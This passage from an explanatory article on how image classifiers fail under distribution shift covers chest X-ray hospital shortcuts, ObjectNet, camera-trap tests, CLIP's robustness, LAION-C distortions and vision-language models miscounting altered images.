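$$w(s,y) = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

where $P(y)$ is how common the label is in the whole collection and $P(y \mid s)$ is how common it is at that hospital. In the earlier example, pneumonia appears in 15.5% of all patients. Each of hospital A's 300 cases gets a weight of 0.155 / 0.30, or about 0.52, and each of hospital B's ten cases gets 0.155 / 0.01, or 15.5. Both groups then have a total weight of 155. But half of what the network learns about pneumonia now depends on ten patients, whom it may simply memorize. If hospital B had no cases at all, the formula would divide by zero. This is the situation with the COVID-19 detectors, and no weighting can repair it. Developers would need new images.

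Balancing by hospital also leaves other shortcuts, such as the differences between departments at Mount Sinai. Some shortcuts exist at every hospital because they come from medical practice. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that it may then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) found a related weakness. They used each patient's earlier clinical information to estimate how likely a diagnosis was before the X-ray. When they matched or reweighted patients to break the link between that estimate and the diagnosis, the models' performance fell.

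Another remedy is to remove the cue from the images. Developers can crop or cover the metal tokens, but most of the grid squares in an NIH image are each enough to identify the hospital without them. Other methods train the network to keep information about the hospital out of its internal features. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that this reduced the hospital information in the features but did not reliably improve performance at a new hospital. Pretraining on unlabelled images from several hospitals helped more, raising the AUROC at an unseen hospital by about 0.095.

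One reason for the mixed result is that a network may contain information about the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) shows that researchers can recover where a brain scan was made even from the features of an untrained network, which has learned no shortcut. Removing the information can also do harm, because hospitals differ in how severe their patients' disease is. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a method that suppresses every difference between hospitals may discard medically useful ones along with the shortcut.

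Testing at hospitals that supplied no training images can reveal a shortcut but doesn't remove it. Developers who have images from several hospitals can hold out each hospital in turn, train on the rest and test on the one left out. A good result doesn't prove that a network detects disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If either is related to the disease at both the training and test hospitals, a network that relies on it will pass the test, then fail at another hospital where the relation is different.

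Editing images can catch some of these cases because it changes one feature at a time. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a healthy X-ray, so that researchers can check whether a classifier's estimates for other diseases also rise. They did rise in existing classifiers, but some of the increases may be reasonable because different lung diseases can look alike. A radiologist still has to judge which increases are errors.

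### Recent tests at unfamiliar hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. One was the convolutional type that Zech and colleagues used, and the other was a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

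The rankings remained accurate. For the convolutional network, average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 across the eight conditions that could be tested at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 across ten conditions, probably because panels of radiologists had labelled those images, whereas the NIH labels came from software that processed written reports. A model can therefore look better at a new hospital just because the labels there are more accurate.

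The classifiers flagged patients whose scores reached a threshold, but the thresholds had been set using NIH images and worked poorly at Stanford. The convolutional network detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH, but only one of 121 cases (0.8%) at Stanford, where the transformer detected none. Yet the convolutional network still ranked Stanford's patients well for edema, with an AUROC above 0.82. If every score is lower at a new hospital, the order of the patients stays the same, but few or none of them reach the old threshold.

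*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which a network trained on NIH images detected only 0.1% of the positive cases in another large American collection. No network design was consistently robust, and the drop in performance depended more on the pair of collections than on the network.

Large pretrained models, often called foundation models, could do better because they have learned from many more images. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) compared two of them and found that one, Google's CXR-Foundation, performed consistently on both datasets. But researchers often can't confirm that a hospital's images are new to such a model. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis screening, notes that a model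 called CheXficient was developed using the Hanoi collection, so testing it on those images can't count as external. The records don't show whether the audit's other pretrained models were trained on the test images. The audit's conventional network, whose training data were known, was nearly perfect on images from its own source and much weaker on two outside collections.

Not every model loses much performance at a new hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from October 2025, includes a chest CT classifier whose AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 at outside hospitals and a commercial prostate cancer detector whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. The review covers just six studies, and developers may be less likely to publish failures than successes. Still, it shows that large drops are avoidable for some tasks.

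### Whether a warning could catch the errors

DeGrave and colleagues argued that developers should have to examine a model with tools such as saliency maps before hospitals use it. Some vendors and guidelines also treat the maps as a safeguard for individual patients, on the assumption that a doctor will notice when the model has used the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps could serve as this safeguard by measuring how strongly each one was concentrated on the chest.

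Adding this measure to the model's confidence hardly helped to separate correct decisions from wrong ones, raising the AUROC by at most 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relation reversed between hospitals. After accounting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at NIH and fewer in Hanoi, so an alarm tuned at NIH would have used the maps in the wrong direction in Hanoi. Saliency maps may still help researchers find a shortcut that recurs across thousands of images, which is how DeGrave and colleagues used them, but they gave almost no warning about a particular patient.

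Confidence was more useful, though still weak. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong, compared with 42% of the half with the highest confidence. Keeping only that half would also discard many correct findings, and filtering positive findings can't recover patients the model never flagged, such as those with edema at Stanford.

### Outside testing as a regulatory expectation

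The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing on data from outside sites but has no general rule that requires it. Its guidance on planned updates to AI devices says that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. Such guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, although the FDA can ask for more evidence when it reviews a particular device. The FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers the whole life of such products, was still a draft in July 2026.

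Even under a strict rule, each hospital would have to test the model on its own X-rays, because a threshold that suits the test sites may not suit the next one. To estimate a model's sensitivity for one condition to within about 10 percentage points, a hospital needs around 100 confirmed cases. Edema appeared in 2.2% of the NIH test images. At that rate, radiologists would have to label about 4,500 X-rays to find 100 cases. The hospital would need to repeat the test after it bought new scanners or its mix of patients changed.

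## ObjectNet and camera traps: familiar things in unfamiliar settings

A new hospital has different scanners, patients and labels all at once, so researchers can't tell from a drop in accuracy which difference caused it. Researchers who study everyday objects can control conditions more closely, either by specifying how people photograph each object or by using fixed cameras.

### Photographs taken to order

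Most image collections consist of photographs that people chose to share online. A chair in these photographs is usually upright and in a room where chairs belong. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) describe a test set for which they paid 5,982 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes.

Each worker picked an object they owned from a list of ten. Their phone showed them which room to use (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. An animation demonstrated the rotation by turning a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. The box stayed on the camera screen as a guide, and most workers could align the object with it to within about 20 degrees. The team almost never showed workers a picture of the object,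 because they might then have chosen one that looked like the example.

The workers took 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000, about 160 for each of 313 kinds of object. Workers who didn't own the right object often photographed a picture of one on a screen. These photographs made up 23% of the total, and the team removed them because they were very easy for classifiers to recognize.

ObjectNet has no training set because training and test pictures from the same collection effort could share patterns that a large network would detect and a person would not. Its licence also forbids using the pictures to adjust a model's weights. Every picture has a red border one pixel wide that marks it as test material, so that people can check whether it has ended up in training data. Developers must remove the border before a test.

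### Why random rooms break a shortcut

Suppose that a classifier has to tell frying pans from pillows, and that the two are equally common. In its training pictures, 90% of pans are in kitchens and 10% in bedrooms, and for pillows it is the other way round. If an object's shape $s$ and its room $r$ are independent once we know what the object is, then the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{pan}\mid s,r)}{P(\text{pillow}\mid s,r)} = \frac{P(\text{pan})}{P(\text{pillow})}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{pan})}{P(s\mid\text{pillow})}\times\frac{P(r\mid\text{pan})}{P(r\mid\text{pillow})}$$

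Now suppose a pan is lying on a bed, seen from an angle where its shape favors "pan" over "pillow" by only 4 to 1. The bedroom favors "pillow" by 9 to 1, so the odds of a pan are 4 to 9. The classifier therefore answers "pillow" with 69% confidence, which is the best possible answer for its training distribution.

When the room is chosen at random, pans and pillows are equally likely to be in a bedroom, so the last ratio is 1 and the correct odds are 4 to 1 for the pan. A classifier trained on the old pictures still multiplies by one ninth, so it misclassifies the pan. The same reasoning applies to viewpoint and rotation.

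Random assignment also avoids the need to photograph every combination. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations give 600 combinations for each kind of object, nearly four times the number of pictures ObjectNet has of it. The smaller set still breaks the link between room and label, because each kind of object only has to appear in each room about equally often.

But randomizing the rotation also makes rare views common. A classifier that ignores the room may still fail on a chair seen from underneath because its training data included few such views. A fall in accuracy on ObjectNet therefore reflects both lost shortcuts and unfamiliar appearances, and the total doesn't show how much each contributes. Some correlations with the label also remain. Barbu and colleagues note that certain objects tend to have certain colors, that people hold some objects more often than others, and that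 some objects are hard to turn upside down.

### The fall in 2019

The team tested six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018, all trained on ImageNet. ObjectNet shares 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet. For those classes, the classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet's pictures than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152 classified 29% of these ObjectNet pictures correctly. Newer classifiers did better on both sets, but the gap between the sets had not narrowed in six years. In a preliminary test, seven people asked to name the objects in the scenes scored around 95%.

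To find out what caused the fall, the researchers compared ResNet-152's accuracy across settings. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 15 for viewpoints and 20 for rotations. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of each setting. The team ranked the rooms separately for each kind of object before averaging, so the "best room" can differ from one object to the next, partly by luck. With about 40 pictures per object in each room, chance alone would put the best of four rooms more than 10 points above the worst. The overall fall of 40 to 45 points doesn't depend on this ranking.

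Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet, to see how much a few of its pictures would help. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the pictures and tested it on others. Eight pictures per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, 16 raised it to 45%, and 64 raised it only to 50%. In an earlier survey of eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had added about 37 points on average. The gain may have been smaller on ObjectNet because it has fewer shortcuts that a model can learn from a few pictures. Retraining the whole network might have helped more.

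### What cropping recovers

The computer vision researcher Ali Borji raised the main objection. ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, but ObjectNet pictures often contain several, and only one counts as the right answer. A classifier that answers "table" for a picture of a banana on a table gets no credit. In *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020), he drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the 113 shared classes and ran six classifiers on the contents of the boxes alone.

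Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole pictures, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own results for whole pictures. His whole-picture results were lower than theirs, possibly because he didn't use altered copies of each test picture to improve the predictions. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. He estimated that even a gain of 30 points over the original results would leave accuracy at least 15 points below that on ImageNet.

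Borji also found some wrong labels, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, and classes that are hard to tell apart, such as bath towels and dishrags. He gave examples of these problems, which lower every classifier's score, but didn't estimate by how much. A fuller version of the study, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), concluded that many of the pictures are hard even for people, which casts some doubt on the 95% human score. That score also isn't comparable with a classifier's accuracy on cropped objects, because the people in that test named the objects they could see in a whole scene, where the surroundings help.

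The original paper therefore overstated how poorly classifiers recognize isolated objects in odd positions. But clutter is also an unfamiliar setting for a classifier trained on tidy pictures, and in ordinary use the classifier receives images without a box around the object.

### ObjectNet scores since 2019

The gap has since closed for the best models. *Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, compares models trained on billions of captioned web images, which show each object in far more varied views. These models label a picture by matching it to the class names, without any training on ObjectNet.

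| Model | Image parameters | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 classes | ObjectNet, all 313 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| InternVL-C | 5.5 billion | 83.2% | 80.6% | 67.2% |
| Perception Encoder, smallest | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |

The top two models score higher on the 113 ObjectNet classes than on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean ObjectNet is easier, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and so far more possible wrong answers. Most published ObjectNet scores use the 113 classes, and adding the other 200 lowers the best model's score by 9 points. Still, 88% is about three times ResNet-152's accuracy in 2019, and leading models no longer show the drop of 40 to 45 points from ImageNet to ObjectNet that earlier models did.

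Smaller models can still improve on ImageNet while getting worse on ObjectNet. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) describes three methods of further training a small version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned images. All three raised the model's accuracy on ImageNet and lowered it on ObjectNet. The most successful method raised ImageNet accuracy from 64.4% to 66.6% but lowered ObjectNet accuracy from 54.7% to 51.0%.

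### The same animals at a new camera

The example of a cow on a beach in earlier sections comes from a real test picture. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-labelling service a photograph of cows in an Alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

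To measure the problem properly, the researchers used camera traps, which biologists fix in one place to photograph passing animals. Heat or motion triggers the camera, so no photographer chooses the angle or the moment, and the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. The team took 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest and sorted them into 15 kinds of animal, such as coyotes and bobcats, plus empty frames. Ten cameras supplied the training pictures. The test pictures came from the same ten cameras on other days and from nine cameras that the classifier had never encountered. (The last camera helped the researchers decide when to stop training.)

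| Share of animals misclassified | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Both groups of cameras were in the same region and recorded the same species in a similar overall mix, so a change in the animals probably doesn't explain the difference. But each camera had its own mix of species. A network could learn to associate a certain bush with coyotes, much as the X-ray classifiers could use a hospital's metal token, and the bush would be missing at the next camera.

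Cropping removed most of the background and halved the gap, from 22 points to 11. This is consistent with the network using the background but doesn't prove it, since cropping also makes a small animal fill more of the picture. Even after cropping, the error rate at new cameras was more than twice that at familiar ones. Cameras also differ in lighting, type and the angle at which animals pass, which cropping doesn't change. In one series of three cropped pictures from a new camera, the network classified a bobcat as a cat every time, with an average confidence of 82%.

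Training on more pictures from the same cameras barely improved accuracy at new ones. It was 80.6% when the team used a quarter of the cropped pictures from each familiar camera, and 83.4% when they used all of them. By a rough fit to the results for each species, it would take 10,000 training examples to reach the accuracy at new cameras that 500 gave at familiar ones. Adding cameras beyond two didn't help either, though the researchers tried only up to ten and expected many more to narrow the gap between familiar and new cameras.

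Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal without naming its species. They scored the detectors from 0 to 100 on how many animals they found and how few false alarms they raised. The detectors scored about 77 at familiar cameras and 71 at new ones. When the researchers took the most confident detection from each short burst of pictures, the score was about 85 at both.

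Camera-trap software has since made use of this difference. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that a classifier's accuracy can fall "catastrophically" in a new region, where some species are also new. They propose running one general animal detector everywhere, then training a classifier for each region on a small number of local pictures. They don't expect a classifier to transfer between regions, so they collect labels only where they are needed. Researchers are still working on classifiers that do transfer. *WildIng* (2026) tests a model on the American pictures and on others from the Serengeti, where both the animals and the landscape differ.

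### Choosing pictures whose surroundings mislead

Commissioning photographs is expensive, and camera traps cover only wildlife. A cheaper approach is to search an existing collection for objects in misleading surroundings. Madras and Zemel (2021) did this in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, using COCO, a set of everyday scenes in which people have outlined and labelled the objects, and an extension of COCO that also labels backgrounds such as sky and grass.

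Their first rule uses those outlines. For an object $Y$ and a possible cue $C$, they averaged the difference in area over all training pictures that contain $Y$:

$$A(C,Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Area}(C) - \text{Area}(Y) \mid Y \text{ is present}\right]$$

$C$ counts as context for $Y$ if $A$ is above 0.05, meaning that the cue typically covers noticeably more of the picture than the object does. By this rule, roads are context for cars and grass is context for cows. A "hard positive" is a picture that has the object but almost none of its context, such as cows on pavement. A "hard negative" has the context without the object, such as a street with no cars.

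Their second rule uses the captions people wrote for each picture. A language model turns the captions into a list of numbers representing the whole scene, and the rule compares this list with the average for pictures that contain the object. A photograph of a giraffe with white cows far behind it is a hard positive for "cow" under this rule because the scene isn't typical for cows. Under the first rule, the same picture is easy because the cows are standing on grass.

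The researchers then compared ordinary training with methods that sort the training pictures into four groups, such as cars with roads, cars without roads, roads without cars, and neither. Reweighting makes each picture in a rare group count for more, like the weights for hospitals in the X-ray example. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

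$$\max_{c}\left(\ell_c(f) + \frac{K}{\sqrt{n_c}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_c(f)$ is the average loss in group $c$, $n_c$ is the number of pictures in it, and the constant $K$ puts extra emphasis on small groups.

For comparison, the researchers also used Waterbirds, an older test of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The table shows each method's AUROC on the hard pictures, averaged over twelve kinds of object for the two COCO tests.

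| Training method | Waterbirds | COCO, first rule (objects) | COCO, second rule (captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.691 | 0.865 | 0.826 |
| Reweighted by group | 0.744 | 0.905 | 0.849 |
| Group DRO | 0.929 | 0.911 | 0.849 |

Group DRO looks like a major improvement on Waterbirds, but on real scenes it barely beats reweighting, and the two perform equally well when captions are used to define the hard pictures. Most of this difference comes from how well the groups cover the misleading features in the images. In Waterbirds, the only such feature is the land or water background, which the four groups describe exactly, while real scenes can contain others that the groups don't cover.

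For the picture of cows on pavement, ordinary training gave "cow" a probability of about 0.6% and group DRO gave it about 50%. For the picture of cows behind a giraffe, ordinary training gave about 74% and group DRO about 25%. Group DRO had learned to rely less on grass, so it did better when the grass was missing but worse when there was grass and the cows were hard to see. The methods that did better on hard pictures tended to do worse on easy ones.

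Results depend on the measure as well as the pictures. On Waterbirds, a method that samples pictures from common groups less often had a worst-group error rate of 14.6%, compared with 10.8% for group DRO and 40% for ordinary training. This simple method achieved most of the improvement in worst-group error, but its AUROC was only 0.778.

This comparison somewhat favors the group-based methods, because Madras and Zemel chose the twelve kinds of object for which ordinary training did worst on pictures the first rule counts as hard, and they built the groups from the same context cues that rule uses. To use these methods, a developer also has to know in advance which surroundings might mislead the model, and to have them labelled. Madras and Zemel report that having this information mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

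### A missile seen from another angle

The US Air Force encountered the viewpoint problem when it tested experimental software for recognizing targets. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). The software performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above, and Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

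Simpson's 90% was the software's confidence, although people sometimes retell the story as a system that seemed 90% accurate and turned out to be 25% accurate. He said the software was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". If its confidence was that high on most of its mistakes, a rule that sent only doubtful detections to a human analyst would have missed most of those mistakes. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. His account is the only public evidence, and it doesn't include the number of test images or the kind of model.

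The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it can't show which of them caused the failure. An ObjectNet-style test would vary them separately. For example, it could use one sensor and two angles, with either one missile or several at each angle, giving four conditions. If accuracy fell only in the two steep-angle conditions, the developers would need more views from above. If it fell only with several missiles, they would need more crowded scenes, or a detector to separate the missiles first, as Borji's boxes did for bananas.

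An air force has more trouble than a university collecting pictures of objects at 50 rotations, because it cannot reposition a rival army's missiles the way workers can turn a teapot upside down in their own kitchens. Defense One noted that the military may have many images of one type, such as overhead views from satellites and drones, and very few of any other. Developers have therefore started to generate artificial training images from real ones.

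## Models trained on billions of web images

Artificial images can fill only the gaps that developers anticipate. Since 2021, many developers have also trained models on hundreds of millions or even billions of lightly filtered web images, relying on their variety to cover situations that nobody thought to list. The best of these models no longer lose accuracy on ObjectNet. It is harder to establish whether they can handle unfamiliar images in general, because with so much training data it is often unclear which images are still unfamiliar.

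### Accuracy beyond what the ordinary test predicts

A better classifier usually does better on unfamiliar pictures too, so a high score on a shifted test doesn't show that a model is especially good at handling the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two effects. They compared many ImageNet classifiers' accuracy on the ordinary test with their accuracy on shifted test sets, and found that the first predicted the second well. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

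$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{ord}}(f)\big)$$

Here $A_{\text{ord}}$ and $A_{\text{shift}}$ are the model's accuracies on the two tests, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to ordinary classifiers.

In an invented example, classifiers with 70% accuracy on the ordinary test typically get 40% on sketches, and those with 80% get 52%. A straight line through these points predicts that a classifier with 76% should get 47.2% on sketches. If it gets 67.2%, it is 20 points above the line, so its effective robustness is 20 points. A classifier that improves from 76% to 86% on the ordinary test and from 47.2% to 59.2% on sketches is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is still zero because it is still on the line.

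### CLIP's advantage came from its pictures

CLIP, the OpenAI model that learned from captioned images, was the first widely known model to rise far above the line. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pictures with captions from the web. At each training step, CLIP computes a similarity $s_{ij}$ between every picture $i$ and every caption $j$ in a batch of $n$ pairs, and training lowers

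$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

together with a matching term for the captions. This is the softmax from the first section, with the captions in the batch taking the place of fixed classes. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP selects the most similar one.

CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures, was about as accurate as a standard ResNet on the ordinary ImageNet test and far more accurate on sketches, artworks and ObjectNet. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy on the ordinary test rose considerably, but its average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly.

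CLIP differed from earlier classifiers mainly in learning from captions instead of labels and from web pictures instead of ImageNet. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of these two differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They recovered the original web text for many of ImageNet's photographs, so they could train on the same pictures with either captions or labels. Training on captions added little or no effective robustness. CLIP's gain in robustness came mainly from its more varied training pictures.

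### Broader learning or familiar test pictures

Varied training pictures could help in two ways. They might lead a model to learn features that also work in styles it has never encountered. Or the web collection might contain pictures like those in the test, such as sketches of dogs, which are common on the web but rare in ImageNet. The test would then no longer be out-of-distribution for that model.

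Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well mainly because its training data includes pictures similar to the test pictures, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They took LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, removed those that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's own training pictures do, and retrained the model on the rest. It did worse on some tests but remained accurate overall, so close matches could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

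Their second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed drawings, paintings and other renditions from the training data and trained CLIP models on natural photographs alone. These models were much worse at recognizing renditions, so much of CLIP's success with renditions had come from having them in its training data.

The two results are compatible if the first round of filtering left many sketches in the collection that didn't closely match a test picture. A model trained on those can recognize a new sketch without having seen a near-copy of it, but it does need to have seen sketches. It generalizes within a style, but much less from one style to another. A web-trained model's good score on sketches is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate on a kind of picture that the web lacks.

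### Rare concepts gain slowly

The web contains pictures of almost everything, but in very unequal numbers. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in several web collections and compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on those collections. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its count. The pattern persisted after they controlled for how similar the training and test pictures were.

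If a concept makes up a share $p$ of a collection of $N$ pictures, the relation is approximately

$$A = a + b\log_{10}(Np) = a + b\log_{10}N + b\log_{10}p$$

If $b$ is 10 percentage points, each 10-point gain in accuracy requires ten times as many pictures. A concept with 40% accuracy at 1,000 pictures would need 10,000 to reach 50% and a million to reach 70%.

The formula also shows why a larger collection doesn't close the gap between common and rare concepts. Collecting ten times as many pictures in the same way adds 10 points to both. A concept that is 1,000 times as common as another stays 30 points ahead, whatever $N$ is, until the common one approaches 100%. Targeted collection can close the gap because it raises $p$ for the rare concept alone. If that concept has 1,000 pictures, adding 9,000 more has the same effect on it as making the whole collection ten times as large, which could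 take billions of pictures.

The relation holds on average across many concepts, so a rare but distinctive object may be easy to recognize and a common one hard. It also concerns single concepts, so it doesn't cover rare combinations of common things, such as a cow on a beach.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

For years, researchers tested classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test pictures with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts such as heavy compression. These distortions were unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet's clean photographs. But in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures. They searched LAION for the ImageNet-C distortions by name and easily found matching pictures. A model trained on web images may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it saw these distortions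 in training, rather than because it can handle unexpected ones.

The team replaced ImageNet-C's distortions with six artificial ones, each at five strengths, and applied them to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat". To check that the new images were less familiar than ImageNet-C, they used a standard measure of the distance between each set's image features and LAION's. The distance was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The features came from a CLIP model, so the test measures how unusual the images are to CLIP, which is roughly what the team wanted to know.

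The table shows average accuracy over all five strengths. Random guessing would give about 6%. The CLIP model is a large version adapted to ImageNet, and EVA-G is the large model with the highest overall score.

| Distortion | What it does | CLIP | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of a similar color | 52.6% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
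| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 49.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and offsets the color channels | 68.2% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares much lighter or darker | 98.6% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping figures | 55.4% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
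| Stickers | Covers the picture with small patches of other pictures | 22.4% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| All six | | 57.8% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

ResNet-50 scored only 19.9% overall. EVA-G beat it by less than 9 points on ordinary ImageNet but by almost 48 points here, so large recent models have improved more on strange distortions than on ordinary images.

The comparison with people needs some care. Nineteen students each had 2.5 seconds to view a picture and two more to click on a class. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" column combines several people, each the best of perhaps six who saw that distortion. Two of EVA-G's three largest leads over people also come from distortions that hide the object. At the strongest setting, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and some models still answer correctly, probably by using the bits of background that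 remain visible. This is the same shortcut as in the cow example, and it works here because the photographs show objects in their usual surroundings.

Training on web images also doesn't guarantee a high score on the distorted images. Two medium-sized vision transformers scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ordinary ImageNet, but on the distorted images the one first trained on LAION scored 36.4%, while the one first trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1%. The LAION model divides each image into larger patches, which may explain part of the difference.

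Li and colleagues retrained a large LAION model on about 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions to find out whether the distortions had destroyed the information in the pictures. The model's average accuracy on distorted pictures rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell by less than a point. Most of its original errors had therefore come from unfamiliarity with the distortions, which training on billions of web pictures had not fixed.

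### A dog with five legs

Distorted pictures are hard for people too. The next tests use clear pictures in which one familiar detail is wrong. They test vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add a leg to 68 mammals and 23 birds. They then asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. Only 2.1% of the answers were correct. The team also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, and added optical illusions and grids with one odd cell. Average accuracy across all seven groups was 17.05%, and 75.7% of answers were the expected wrong answer, such as four legs for a five-legged mammal. All five models answered every question correctly on a sample of the unaltered subjects.

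A model could arrive at the usual count by weighing what a picture shows against how rare five-legged dogs are. Suppose that one photographed dog in a million has five legs, and that the features in a picture favor five legs over four by 10,000 to 1. The odds of five legs are still only 1 to 100, so the best answer is "four", with 99% confidence. This works well on the web, where an apparent fifth leg is usually a tail or part of another dog. A billion more ordinary photographs would only confirm that five-legged dogs are rare. The method fails when a tester makes five-legged dogs common in the test images, and it would also fail on photographs of real dogs with five legs.

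The models' visual features contained the right count. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, the parts that turn a picture into numbers, and it distinguished altered leg counts from normal ones with 95% accuracy. Removing the background raised average accuracy on the original questions from 17% to 38%, so part of the problem was that the surroundings made the subject easier to recognize. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the picture hardly helped.

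The results on the grids suggest that knowledge from the web is only one source of the error. The grids' patterns were new, so no model could have memorized them, yet accuracy was just 22%. More than half of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells.

### The same test in 2026

Newer models do far better on this benchmark.

| Model | Who tested it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vo and colleagues | 16.0% |
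| o4-mini (best of the five in 2025) | Vo and colleagues | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4, high setting | ByteDance Seed | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Lan and colleagues | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | ByteDance Seed | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high setting | ByteDance Seed | 73.5% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | ByteDance Seed | 77.4% |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April version | ByteDance Seed | 80.6% |

ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, published its figures to promote its own Seed2.0 models. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent result for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It is lower than ByteDance's result for the older Gemini 3 Flash, so the testers probably used different settings or counted different questions. The rise from below 21% is still too large for such differences to explain fully.

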